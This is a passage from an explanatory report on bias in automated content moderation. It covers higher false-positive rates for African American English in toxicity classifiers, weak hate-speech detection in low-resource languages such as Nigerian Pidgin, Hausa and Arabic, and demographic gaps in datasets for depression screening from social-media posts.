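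Davidson and colleagues' counts from two other collections show how large this effect can be. One holds 1.1 million tweets by people who write mostly in AAE, and the other holds 14.5 million by people who write mostly in "white-aligned" English, so AAE users supply 7% of the total. The n-word with a final "-a", which Black speakers typically use innocuously, appears in about 2.25% of the AAE users' tweets and 0.15% of the other group's. Searching both collections for it would return roughly 24,750 tweets from AAE users and 21,750 from the rest. AAE users would then supply 53% of the tweets instead of 7%, a representation ratio of about 7.5 if the two collections together are the target population.

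The same search would miss nearly 98% of the AAE users' tweets, including most of their ordinary conversation. If annotators then mark most tweets containing the word as offensive, the training data will contain plenty of AAE, nearly all of it labelled as abuse. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) notes that Black adults were already markedly over-represented on Twitter (now X) in its early years.

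### Telling which tweets are in AAE

Tweets have no dialect labels, so most later studies rely on a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They started with an archive of 16 billion tweets from 2013, of which 90 million had coordinates that placed them in a US census block group, an area with about 600 to 3,000 residents. To focus on casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and tweets from accounts with 1,000 or more followers, which left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. For each user, they averaged the percentages of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents in the block groups the tweets came from.

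The model has four categories of language, one for each of these census groups, and it assigns every word of every tweet to one of them:

θ*ₘ* ~ Dirichlet(α π*ᵤ*), *z* ~ θ*ₘ*, *w* ~ φ*_z*

Here π*ᵤ* is the neighbourhood average for user *u*. Each message *m* has its own mix of categories, θ*ₘ*, which varies randomly around that average. A larger α keeps the mix closer to the average. Each word *w* has a category *z* drawn from the message's mix, and φ*_z* gives the frequency of every word in that category.

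Nobody knows the categories or the word frequencies in advance, so the program assigns each word a tentative category, recalculates the frequencies, revises the categories and repeats this 300 times. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore get a low AAE score if its words are more common elsewhere. One person can also write some tweets in AAE and others in standard English.

Blodgett and colleagues checked the results against what linguists know about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as likely in the Black-associated category as in the others, and "sholl" (sure) was about 1,800 times as likely. Habitual "be", which marks something that happens regularly, was 12 times as common in tweets by users whom the model associated with AAE as in white-aligned tweets. They also found that standard language-identification tools did worse on AAE, so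 language filters may remove some of it, including from language models' training data.

The model identifies AAE by its words, some of which also trigger abuse filters. Tweets with high AAE scores may therefore contain more of these trigger words than AAE does in general, which would make a filter appear to flag the dialect more often than it does. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this could have contributed to their results.

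### False positives and flag rates by dialect

Sap and colleagues trained one neural classifier on the Davidson dataset and another on the Founta dataset. They then compared each classifier's errors on test tweets that the Blodgett model had assigned to AAE with its errors on those assigned to white-aligned English. A false positive for a label is a tweet that the classifier gave that label when its actual label was different.

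| Training data | Wrongly given label | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The classifier trained on the Davidson data was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones, even though it wrongly called 46.3% of the AAE tweets without the "offensive" label offensive. This is possible only if nearly all the AAE test tweets had that label. If *q* is the share that didn't, these mistakes amount to 0.463*q* of the AAE tweets. All mistakes on AAE amount to 5.7%, so *q* cannot be more than about 12%. Some of that 12% would be hate speech, which has a separate label. Harmless AAE was therefore scarce in this dataset, and the 46.3% is probably based on fairly few tweets.

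The classifier labelled 1.1% of offensive or hateful AAE tweets as harmless, compared with 7.9% of white-aligned ones, so toxic AAE was not harder for it to detect. Its few misses and many false alarms on AAE tweets resemble the errors of a filter whose cut-off is too low for that group.

Davidson and colleagues trained a simpler classifier, based on words and short phrases, on each of the five datasets and applied the five versions to random samples from their two large collections. Nobody had labelled those tweets for abuse, so the results are ratios of flag rates (AAE users' rate divided by white-aligned users' rate), not false positive rates. In a separate comparison, they used only tweets that contained the same potentially offensive word.

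| Training data and label | All tweets | Tweets with the n-word ("-a") | Tweets with the b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem–Hovy: sexism | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Waseem: sexism | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Davidson: hate speech | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Davidson: offensive | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Founta: hate speech | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Founta: abusive | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

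Comparing tweets that share a word brings most of the ratios much closer to 1, so differences in vocabulary seem to account for a good part of the disparity, but not all of it. The version trained on the Founta data labeled 7.4% of AAE users' tweets with the b-word as hate speech, against 2.7% of white-aligned users' tweets with the same word. A ratio near 1 is also not always reassuring, because it can result from flagging nearly every tweet. The version trained on the Davidson data marked about 99% of tweets with the b-word as offensive in both groups.

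The tweets are not labeled for abuse, so these ratios cannot rule out that one group's tweets really are more abusive. Davidson and colleagues thought this unlikely for racism, since Black Americans are often its targets. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects.

### Dialect is not race

Many Black Americans do not use AAE, or use it only in some settings, and some of its users are not Black. Blodgett and colleagues describe the neighbourhood averages as a rough proxy for an author's likely demographics. A filter that penalises AAE might therefore affect Black users less than the dialect figures suggest.

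Sap and colleagues tested this with 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey, including 3,184 white and 374 Black participants. The percentages below are the average probability that each classifier assigned to a label.

| Label and training data | AAE | White-aligned | Ratio | Black authors | White authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson) | 38.7% | 18.5% | 2.1 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 1.5 |
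| Abusive (Founta) | 24.6% | 11.4% | 2.2 | 10.8% | 7.4% | 1.5 |

The disparity is smaller when race is self-reported, but it remains. A smaller disparity would be expected if the classifiers react to language and only some Black users' tweets are in AAE. The correlation between the AAE score and self-reported race was just 0.21. The ratio of 1.5, based on self-reported race, is therefore more relevant to claims about Black users than the ratio of 2.1, which describes the dialect. Both ratios depend on the assumption that the average tweet is equally toxic in each group. In addition, people willing to give researchers their Twitter names may not be typical.

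### Sampling or labels?

The classifiers might have learned to distrust AAE because keyword sampling supplied too few harmless examples, or because annotators marked harmless examples as offensive.

The best evidence for label bias is an experiment in which Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers about 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each condition. One set of workers saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect and instructions to treat dialect as a proxy for the author's race. A third set had to consider the author's likely race. The percentages who answered "yes" for AAE tweets were:

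| Question | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the "tweet only" condition were statistically significant except the fall from 26.9% to 23.2%. Information about the author clearly changed the labels, but it may not have made them more accurate, since some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white. The study did not retrain a classifier on the new labels to see how much its false positive rate would fall.

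Non-AAE speakers are over-represented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the main crowdwork site, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021). Annotators who use AAE might label it better, but *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found no significant difference between Black and white annotators in how offensive they considered AAE posts. In that study, 641 people rated 15 posts, five of them in AAE without swear words.

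Annotators' attitudes mattered a little more than their race. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the AAE posts racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The scale did predict ratings of posts with anti-Black content, which high scorers were less likely to call racist (a correlation of −0.57). A second study had 173 annotators rate 571 posts, some of them vulgar. Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist. These associations are too weak to explain a fivefold difference in false positive rates by themselves. The classifier trained on the activists' labels still marked AAE users' tweets as sexist twice as often as other users' tweets.

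Annotators may sometimes have been following the labelling scheme. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, interpret "offensive" in the Davidson dataset as covering any text with profanity, whether or not it harms anyone. Under that definition, an annotator is correct to label a friendly tweet with a swear word as offensive, but a platform is wrong to treat that label as a measure of abuse. This is measurement bias, and better annotators or more AAE tweets would not fix it.

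Harris and colleagues also tested which features of AAE cause the flags. They used the Davidson and Founta datasets to train classifiers based on BERT, a neural language model, and ran the classifiers on about 6,000 AAE tweets with swear words. They then replaced the swear words with milder words of similar meaning and ran the classifiers again.

| Label and training data | Original tweets | After replacement |
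|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Abusive (Founta) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hate speech (Founta) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Grammar seemed to matter much less, and Harris and colleagues conclude that the grammatical categories they examined had little effect. The classifier trained on the Davidson data marked 28.5% of all 50,000 AAE tweets in the study as offensive, compared with 27.9% of those with constructions such as habitual "be" and 28.7% of those with markers such as "ain't".

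That comparison covers only AAE tweets, so it cannot show whether the same message would get a lower score in standard grammar. The word-replacement test didn't include white-aligned tweets, and flags on those might have fallen just as much. The replacements were also imperfect, since only 78% of the 50 tweets checked had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed the effect of swear words in a replication, but found that its size depended on how they chose the replacements. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six toxicity and sentiment tools on Twitter, YouTube and interview data. Most still scored AAE expressions differently after controls for grammar, word categories and meaning, so swear words probably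 don't explain all of the difference.

The effects of sampling and labelling are hard to separate because they involve the same words. A keyword search brings in AAE tweets with the n-word, and annotators mark them as offensive. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that even correct labels might not prevent bias, because a classifier can still learn to associate AAE with abuse if most of the AAE in the sample is abusive. A team could measure how much each contributes by taking one random sample and one keyword sample, having annotators label both with and without dialect information, and training a classifier on each of the four combinations. None of these studies made this comparison.

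Some indirect evidence suggests that harmless examples in training data matter. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) discuss earlier results from HateCheck, a set of hand-written test sentences. Four systems correctly classified almost all harmless swearing, but only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs (insults adopted by the group they target). Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online-safety company, suggest that training data contain many harmless swear words but few friendly uses of slurs. They also note that AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most data, so a general shortage of data cannot fully explain the problem.

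Researchers have reduced the disparity but have not settled its cause. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) combined a general classifier with one specialised in AAE, which substantially reduced the bias with little loss of overall performance. This resembles giving each group its own cut-off. According to Harris and colleagues, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) found that correcting the training data was more effective against this bias than common debiasing techniques.

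### Language models as moderators

Platforms are now replacing purpose-built classifiers with language models that are given a written moderation policy as instructions. Google is retiring Perspective. Language models are trained on far more AAE than any of the Twitter datasets contained, so they might do better.

Older classifiers still rate AAE tweets as more toxic than standard English ones. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a widely used open model, on 10,000 tweets in each dialect and found an average toxicity score of 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. A minority of high-scoring tweets raised the AAE average. The median AAE score was only about 0.05, so most AAE tweets were not at risk of removal. Ghimire also reports higher false positive rates for AAE at every usable threshold, but the calculation assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless.

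*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) avoids this assumption by comparing messages that have the same content in standard English and AAE. The study had 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, judge 20 short messages in both versions. Eighteen called the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 judged the AAE versions to express anger more often, by an average of 15 points, though that gap was statistically significant in only nine. The gaps were larger for judgements of professionalism and whether to hire the writer.

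This is the most direct evidence that the problem persists beyond the datasets of the 2010s, and differences in content cannot explain the gap. But the study used only 20 pairs, and messages written to display AAE features may contain more of them than ordinary posts do. It also measured answers to "is this toxic?", not decisions under a platform's policy, so the gap in actual removals could be smaller or larger. If a team uses such a model to label training data for a new filter, the 9-point gap becomes label bias in that filter, and Törnberg warns that the usual check against a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal it.

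Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested reclaimed slurs instead of dialect. They gave four general language models, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective 300 posts, 100 each containing the n-word, the f-word (here a homophobic slur) and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with those judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. For the n-word, the best score was 0.04 and nearly all the others were negative.

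Systems built for moderation did no better as a group. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, although its designers intended it for chatbot requests, not standalone posts. Giving the models a definition of reclaimed language helped some and made others worse. With ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, adding a sentence allowing reclaimed language lowered the average probability of a violation by 13 points for reclaimed uses, but also by 6 points for derogatory ones. Part of the disagreement may reflect missing information, because the annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, which a moderator often cannot know. The general models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, were also fairly old when the results appeared.

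Commercial moderation services have similar trouble with slurs. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them, including OpenAI's and Amazon's, with five million queries. All five over-flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that challenge hate speech, and content about Black people, and they often treated the word "black" as a sign of hate. This can harm anyone who writes about race, whatever their dialect.

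### Removals on real platforms

The evidence so far concerns classifiers, most of which researchers trained or tested outside any platform. There is less evidence about actual removals. Research cited by Hartmann and colleagues indicates that racial minorities, women and sexual minorities often experience more moderation than other users. This is consistent with the classifier results, but also with several other explanations.

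People who post more are more likely to have a post removed, even when a platform treats every post alike. Suppose a platform removes 1% of everyone's posts. Someone who posts 50 times has a 39% chance of losing at least one post, and someone who posts 100 times has a 63% chance. A survey on whether people have ever had a post removed would therefore show a large gap between these two groups.

Even a higher removal rate per post would not show that a filter had misread AAE. Other users may report Black users' posts more often. Human moderators may misjudge them, or a filter may react to the topic, for instance when someone quotes a racist insult to complain about it. Some posts may also break the rules. These explanations can all be partly true, and a shortage of AAE in the training data is only one possible reason for a filter's errors.

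Outsiders can seldom tell whether a user report, a moderator or a filter led to a post's removal, because platforms reveal little about how they moderate. Harris and colleagues could not find out whether software, human moderators or both reviewed a given tweet, so they could not test Twitter's own system. A better test would need a random sample of removed and remaining posts, the users' self-reported race, new labels from people who know African American English, and a record of what led to each removal.

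## Hate-speech detection in countries and languages with little training data

People who post in Nigerian Pidgin or Quechua may have their posts screened by a hate-speech filter trained on almost nothing similar, whereas filters that misclassify African American English were trained on plenty of English. With so little relevant training data, a filter can miss abuse aimed at Pidgin or Quechua speakers and remove their harmless posts. It is hard to say how often either happens, because researchers have mostly tested these filters on collections of posts chosen to include a lot of hate speech.

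### A random sample of Nigerian tweets

*NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) uses a collection of 2.2 billion tweets from 2.8 million users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. About 77% of the tweets were in English, 7% in Nigerian Pidgin (an English-based creole), and 1% each in Hausa and Yoruba. Four annotators, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, labelled tweets as hateful (attacking people for a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or sex), offensive (insulting on other grounds) or neutral.

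The first 1,607 training tweets came from keyword sampling. A model trained on those scored 100 million others, annotators labelled 100 tweets from the top-scoring tenth, and the team retrained the model. Repeating this cycle 25 times added 2,405 tweets.

The team tested on two sets of tweets. The first held 1,965 tweets that at least one of ten models had rated as very likely to be hateful, and half of them were. The second was a random sample of about 30,000 tweets, of which only 49, or 0.16%, were hateful. A search for the team's keywords would have missed about 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample.

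The scores below are average precision. A model ranks all the tweets from most to least likely to be hateful, and the measure averages precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) over every possible cut-off. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about 0.16%, the share of tweets here that are hateful.

| Model | Labelled data it learned from | Selected tweets | Random sample |
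|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None, only instructions | 60.3% | 3.1% |
| Perspective | Mixed sources | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| XLM-T | US posts | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| XLM-T | Nigerian tweets about Fulani herdsmen | 68.9% | 3.3% |
| XLM-T | Nigerian tweets about protests and an election | 63.7% | 1.9% |
| XLM-T | NaijaHate | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| BERTweet | NaijaHate | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| NaijaXLM-T | NaijaHate | 89.3% | 33.7% |

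### Why precision collapses when hate is rare

Much of the drop between the last two columns is not specific to Nigeria. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts are hateful, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 1,000 | 800 |
| Harmless | 99,000 | 1,980 |

A detector that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would flag 2,780 posts in a sample of 100,000 where 1% are hateful. Only 800 of those flags would be correct, a precision of 29%. On a test set with 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts, the same detector would make 800 correct flags and 20 wrong ones, a precision of 98%. In a sample of 100,000 posts at the Nigerian rate of 0.16%, it would make 128 correct flags and 1,997 wrong ones, a precision of 6%. For half its flags to be correct at that rate, its false positive rate would have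 to fall from 2% to about 0.13%.

### What local data changed

The rarity of hate speech lowers every model's score on the random sample, so it cannot explain the differences between models. The four XLM-T rows show the same model, already trained on tweets in many languages, after further training on different labelled examples. It scored 0.6% after training on American examples and 22.5% after training on the NaijaHate examples. After the American training, it wrongly gave very high hate scores to tweets containing a Hausa phrase for "How are you", because one word in the phrase is spelled like an antisemitic slur.

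Local examples did not help much if they covered only a narrow topic. Training on the dataset about herdsmen, for instance, did little to help the model detect misogyny. Part of the gain from NaijaHate may also come from shared definitions of hate speech, since the same annotators labelled the training and test tweets under the same guidelines.

A second comparison avoids that problem. Tonneau and colleagues trained the model on which XLM-T is based on 198 million unlabelled Nigerian tweets, the same number of tweets as XLM-T's worldwide training set. They then trained both versions on the same NaijaHate labels. The Nigerian version scored 33.1% and XLM-T 22.5%. This is fairly good evidence that a lack of Nigerian text was itself a cause of errors, because the amount of data, the design and the labels were the same.

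More Nigerian text did not help much beyond that, as training on all 2.2 billion tweets gave 33.7%. BERTweet, trained on English-language tweets, did equally well, probably because most Nigerian tweets are in English. A model given extra training on Nigerian Pidgin news scored only 19.1%, so text from the right country seems to be of limited use if it is too formal.

Even the best models are too inaccurate to remove posts automatically, so the study estimated how many tweets human moderators would have to read. Reviewing the top-scoring 1% (about 9,200 tweets a day) would catch 60% of hateful tweets, and roughly one in ten of the reviewed tweets would be hateful. Reviewing the top 10% would still catch only 76%. The 60% figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points because the sample contained only 49 hateful tweets.

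### One day of Twitter

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to eight languages and four countries. It drew 20,000 tweets at random for each language and country from all 375 million posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. Three annotators labelled each sampled tweet, and on average 0.7% were hateful.

The team tested Perspective, popular open classifiers and two small language models from 2024. For each language, the table gives the best model's average precision on the random tweets and its score on existing research datasets.

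| Language | Research datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| German | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Turkish | 31.4% | 6.5% |

The five European languages average 23.1%, and the other three average 9.3%. English ranks near the bottom despite having the most labelled data, so a shortage of data alone cannot explain the ranking.

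This is partly because hate speech is more common in some countries than in others. The next table compares Perspective's scores in four countries with the precision of the hypothetical detector above, which has the same error rates everywhere.

| Country | Hateful tweets | Precision of the imaginary detector | Perspective's average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 41% | 42.9% |
| United States | 0.5% | 17% | 12.3% |
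| Nigeria | 0.3% | 11% | 8.6% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 7% | 9.1% |

The resemblance is only rough, because precision at one cut-off is not the same as average precision, but it suggests that the rarity of hate speech in Kenya and Nigeria explains much of Perspective's low scores there. The imaginary detector meets equalised odds, yet its flags are far more likely to be wrong in Kenya than in India. Rarity does not explain everything, because a classifier trained on Nigerian data scored 30.9% on the same Nigerian tweets.

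Tonneau and colleagues also found no significant correlation, across the 12 samples, between performance and the number of labelled posts available (−0.47). Performance did correlate with how closely the targets of hate in research datasets matched the targets on Twitter (0.76). Political hate, for example, made up as much as 66% of hateful tweets in German, but researchers have seldom collected it. Underrepresenting some kinds of hate is also a form of representation bias, and adding more posts of the usual kinds would not remove it. However, these correlations rest on only 12 samples, and the performance measure itself depends on how common hate is.

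The models also gave high hate scores to tweets that were only offensive. On average, 32% of the 50 tweets that the best model for each sample rated most hateful were offensive but not hateful.

Human review would again have to cover a lot of posts. Reading the top-scoring 10% of tweets would mean reading from 19,300 a day for Kenya to 5.1 million for English, though platforms' private models and user reports may reduce this workload. Moderators would find 70% to 90% of the hate in most of the samples, but only 40% in Turkish, a language Perspective does not support. This share depends much less than precision does on how rare hate is, so it is better evidence that Turkish speakers get worse protection.

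### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

After the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, asked for an independent examination of Meta's Arabic and Hebrew moderation. The consultancy BSR published the results in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022), a rare outside review of a platform's errors. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of speakers, and had probably missed more rule-breaking content in Hebrew.

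Scarce resources seem to have led Meta to leave up abuse in Hebrew and remove too much in Arabic. Meta had no classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew and had just lost Hebrew-speaking moderators. It did have an Arabic classifier, but BSR thought it was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic. That dialect is less common, and the classifier learned from the decisions of reviewers who may not have understood it. If so, the classifier had both representation bias and label bias, but the review did not measure either.

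Other causes were unrelated to training data. Meta's rules against praising terrorist organisations draw on US legal lists, and Hamas governed Gaza, so Palestinians were more likely to break the rules when discussing politics. A contractor blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques, while working from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. BSR also found wrongful removals of Israeli posts and missed incitement against Israelis. Nobody had data on how often users in each country broke the rules, so BSR could not determine what removal rates would have been fair.

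Meta (2023) reported that it had completed its Hebrew classifier and would identify Arabic dialects automatically. War broke out a month later. According to the Middle East Institute (MEI), Meta admitted internally that it had not used the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked data. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) describes managers making the automatic filters stricter in the Palestinian territories than elsewhere. Such a policy choice leads to unequal treatment however good the training data are.

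Meta (2024) then narrowed its ban on "praise" to "glorification" and added moderation resources for Hebrew. According to extracts from a Guardian report published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta still had no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew, though it said it checked accuracy in other ways. The free-expression group Article 19 complained in *Israel and Palestine* that Meta was still removing too much Palestinian content and too little incitement in Hebrew.

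In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. Since November 2024, a new system has sent Arabic posts to moderators likely to know the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update gives no error rates from before or after the change. The Oversight Board had urged Meta to carry out BSR's recommendation to track how much content attacks each protected group, but Meta dropped it, citing limited resources.

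### Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua

A low-resource language is one without enough good, varied training data, however many people speak it. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) studied four such languages. Three have about 80 million speakers or more, and the fourth, Quechua, has about 10 million. The researchers interviewed moderators and others, and they surveyed 562 frequent social media users about whether a platform had ever removed or restricted their content.

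| Language group | Had content removed or restricted |
|---|---|
| Tamil | 57.8% |
| Quechua | 42.2% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41.4% |
| Swahili | 22.4% |

These percentages include both mistaken and correct removals, and the survey has no English-speaking group for comparison. Frequent users also have more posts that could be removed. The low Swahili figure does not necessarily mean that moderation is working well, since about three quarters of the Swahili group were worried about hate speech.

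According to the interviews, companies often assigned moderators content in dialects they did not speak, which led to errors. Some Quechua speakers chose Quechua over Spanish because platforms often left it unmoderated. This gives them more freedom but presumably also protects abuse in Quechua. Local researchers had built datasets and tools but often felt ignored by technology companies. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 AI experts working on the same four languages and likewise concluded that social and political factors matter as well as scarce data.

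Collecting more text is difficult. Ajayi, Umwari and colleagues (2025), in *Language Diversity*, found that Yoruba, Kinyarwanda and Amharic are sparse on Reddit and often mixed with English. Language detectors were almost perfect on news articles but performed poorly on the Reddit posts, so a platform might send such posts to the wrong classifier. The researchers recommend news as a more reliable source of training data. News may be more reliable for general language skills, but the poor result from Pidgin news in Nigeria suggests that it is a weak substitute for posts for training moderation systems.

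### Have large multilingual models narrowed the gap?

The strongest models have narrowed the gap with English on some tests. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models separate safe from unsafe chatbot prompts in ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Amharic. Closed models from the leading companies generally did well, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower on these prompts than on their English translations. Nearly half of the specialised guard models, which companies use as safety filters, had F1 scores of 53% or less (F1 combines precision with the share of unsafe prompts caught).

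Local data helped here too. The best open model, with an average F1 score of 90.6%, had received extra training on African languages. Fine-tuning on AfriGuard's own examples raised Tiny Aya Earth's score from 75.5% to 86.8%. But in *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal* (2026), general multilingual models were better than models specialised for African languages at detecting polarised posts.

Improvements in hate-speech detection can also be smallest in the languages where detection is worst. Sabadin and colleagues gave guard models hateful statements without slurs or swear words, along with harmless sentences that resembled hate, in eleven languages. They measured how often a model ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one, where 50% is chance. Moving from a small model to a larger one of the same family raised the average from 65% to 81% in nine languages, but Arabic rose only from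 55% to 59%, and Hindi in Latin script stayed at 54%.

The larger model missed 77% of the hateful Hindi sentences, but it also wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language. In an audit that reported only false positives, Hindi speakers would therefore have appeared to be the best treated. PolyGuard, another guard model, did no better at ranking sentences in Arabic or Hindi even though its training data included both, so including a language in the training data does not guarantee good performance in it. However, the guard models were designed for chatbot requests and may do worse on this task than models built for moderation.

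AfriGuard has a similar limitation. A language model wrote its prompts in English, and native speakers corrected machine translations of them, so the prompts probably contain less slang and mixing of languages than real posts do. About half of the prompts are unsafe, whereas hateful posts are rare. A model that caught 95% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones would do very well on such a test, but if hateful posts were as rare as they are in Nigeria, only about 3% of the posts it flagged would be hateful.

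## Screening for depression from posts

Adding Black users' posts to training data may not improve depression screening for Black users, even though adding Nigerian text improved hate-speech detection on Nigerian tweets. In a 2024 study of Facebook users, a model trained only on Black users predicted depression in Black users no better than one trained only on White users, and both performed poorly.

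A screening model reads someone's posts and estimates whether that person is depressed, or how severely. It relies on patterns that researchers have linked to depression, such as frequent use of "I", "me" and words for negative emotions.

### Users who announce a diagnosis

Developers training such a model need posts from people whose mental health they know something about. Clinical records are hard to share and expert labelling is slow, so many teams rely on users' own statements about their diagnoses, as *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter* (Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman, 2014) did. A team searches for statements such as "I have been diagnosed with depression", reads the matches to remove any that aren't genuine, and downloads the rest of each user's public posts. Other users, often of similar estimated age and sex, serve as the healthy comparison group. A Reddit dataset built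 in much the same way has 9,921 users with a stated diagnosis and 107,316 controls, according to the review *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025).

The method finds only people who have a diagnosis and mention it publicly. Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than White Americans to receive treatment for depression, so fewer of them may have a diagnosis to announce. An English search phrase also misses people who announce theirs in Spanish.

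Some of the depressed people the dataset misses end up in its comparison group. About 8% of American adults have major depression at any given time, so a random sample of 475 users would include nearly 40 depressed people, most of whom the dataset would label healthy. If people in one ethnic group are more reluctant to disclose depression, the result is both representation bias, because too few of the users labeled depressed come from that group, and label bias, because more of the group's users labeled healthy are actually depressed.

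A model may also learn to recognise people who talk about a diagnosis instead of people who are depressed. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026), a study of eight conditions on Reddit, removed the post that had identified each user, but other disclosures may have remained in the user's history. *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested models built on three common substitutes for a clinical diagnosis. The models did well on data similar to their training data but poorly on actual patients.

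Researchers still use the method. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) applied it to people who said they had ADHD or autism, and acknowledged that the sample over-represents very active users who disclose publicly. It also found that a symptom classifier with an excellent score on its own test data gave confident depression scores to sports banter.

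The main alternative is to recruit people, ask about their mental health and get permission to read their posts. This costs more per person but can reach people who would never announce a diagnosis. A 2026 study of Bluesky and Reddit users, *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression*, recruited adults aged 50 and over, an age group that earlier work had largely neglected.

### Two Twitter datasets

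*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) examines two datasets of users who had announced a diagnosis. The smaller has 950 users and the larger has 2,800, with some users appearing in both. Half the users in each dataset are in the depressed group.

The target population was depressed Twitter users in the United States. Nobody knows its make-up, so the researchers estimated it from Twitter's demographics and two national surveys of depression. Both surveys found depression almost twice as common in women as in men. One survey found no significant differences by race, while the other found depression about 25% more common among White adults. By either estimate, both datasets had too many women and White users and too few Hispanic users. The training portion of the smaller dataset had no Hispanic men at all.

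They trained a fairly simple classifier on each dataset, using word counts, topics and other summaries of each user's tweets. They reported its performance as F1, which combines recall (the share of depressed users that the classifier finds) with precision (the share of flagged users who are depressed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and low if either precision or recall is low, so a classifier cannot score well just by flagging very few people. The table combines Asian, Black and Hispanic users as people of colour because there were too few in each group to test separately. The last two columns are for classifiers trained on rebalanced versions of the larger dataset.

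| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset | Larger, matched to a US survey | Larger, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
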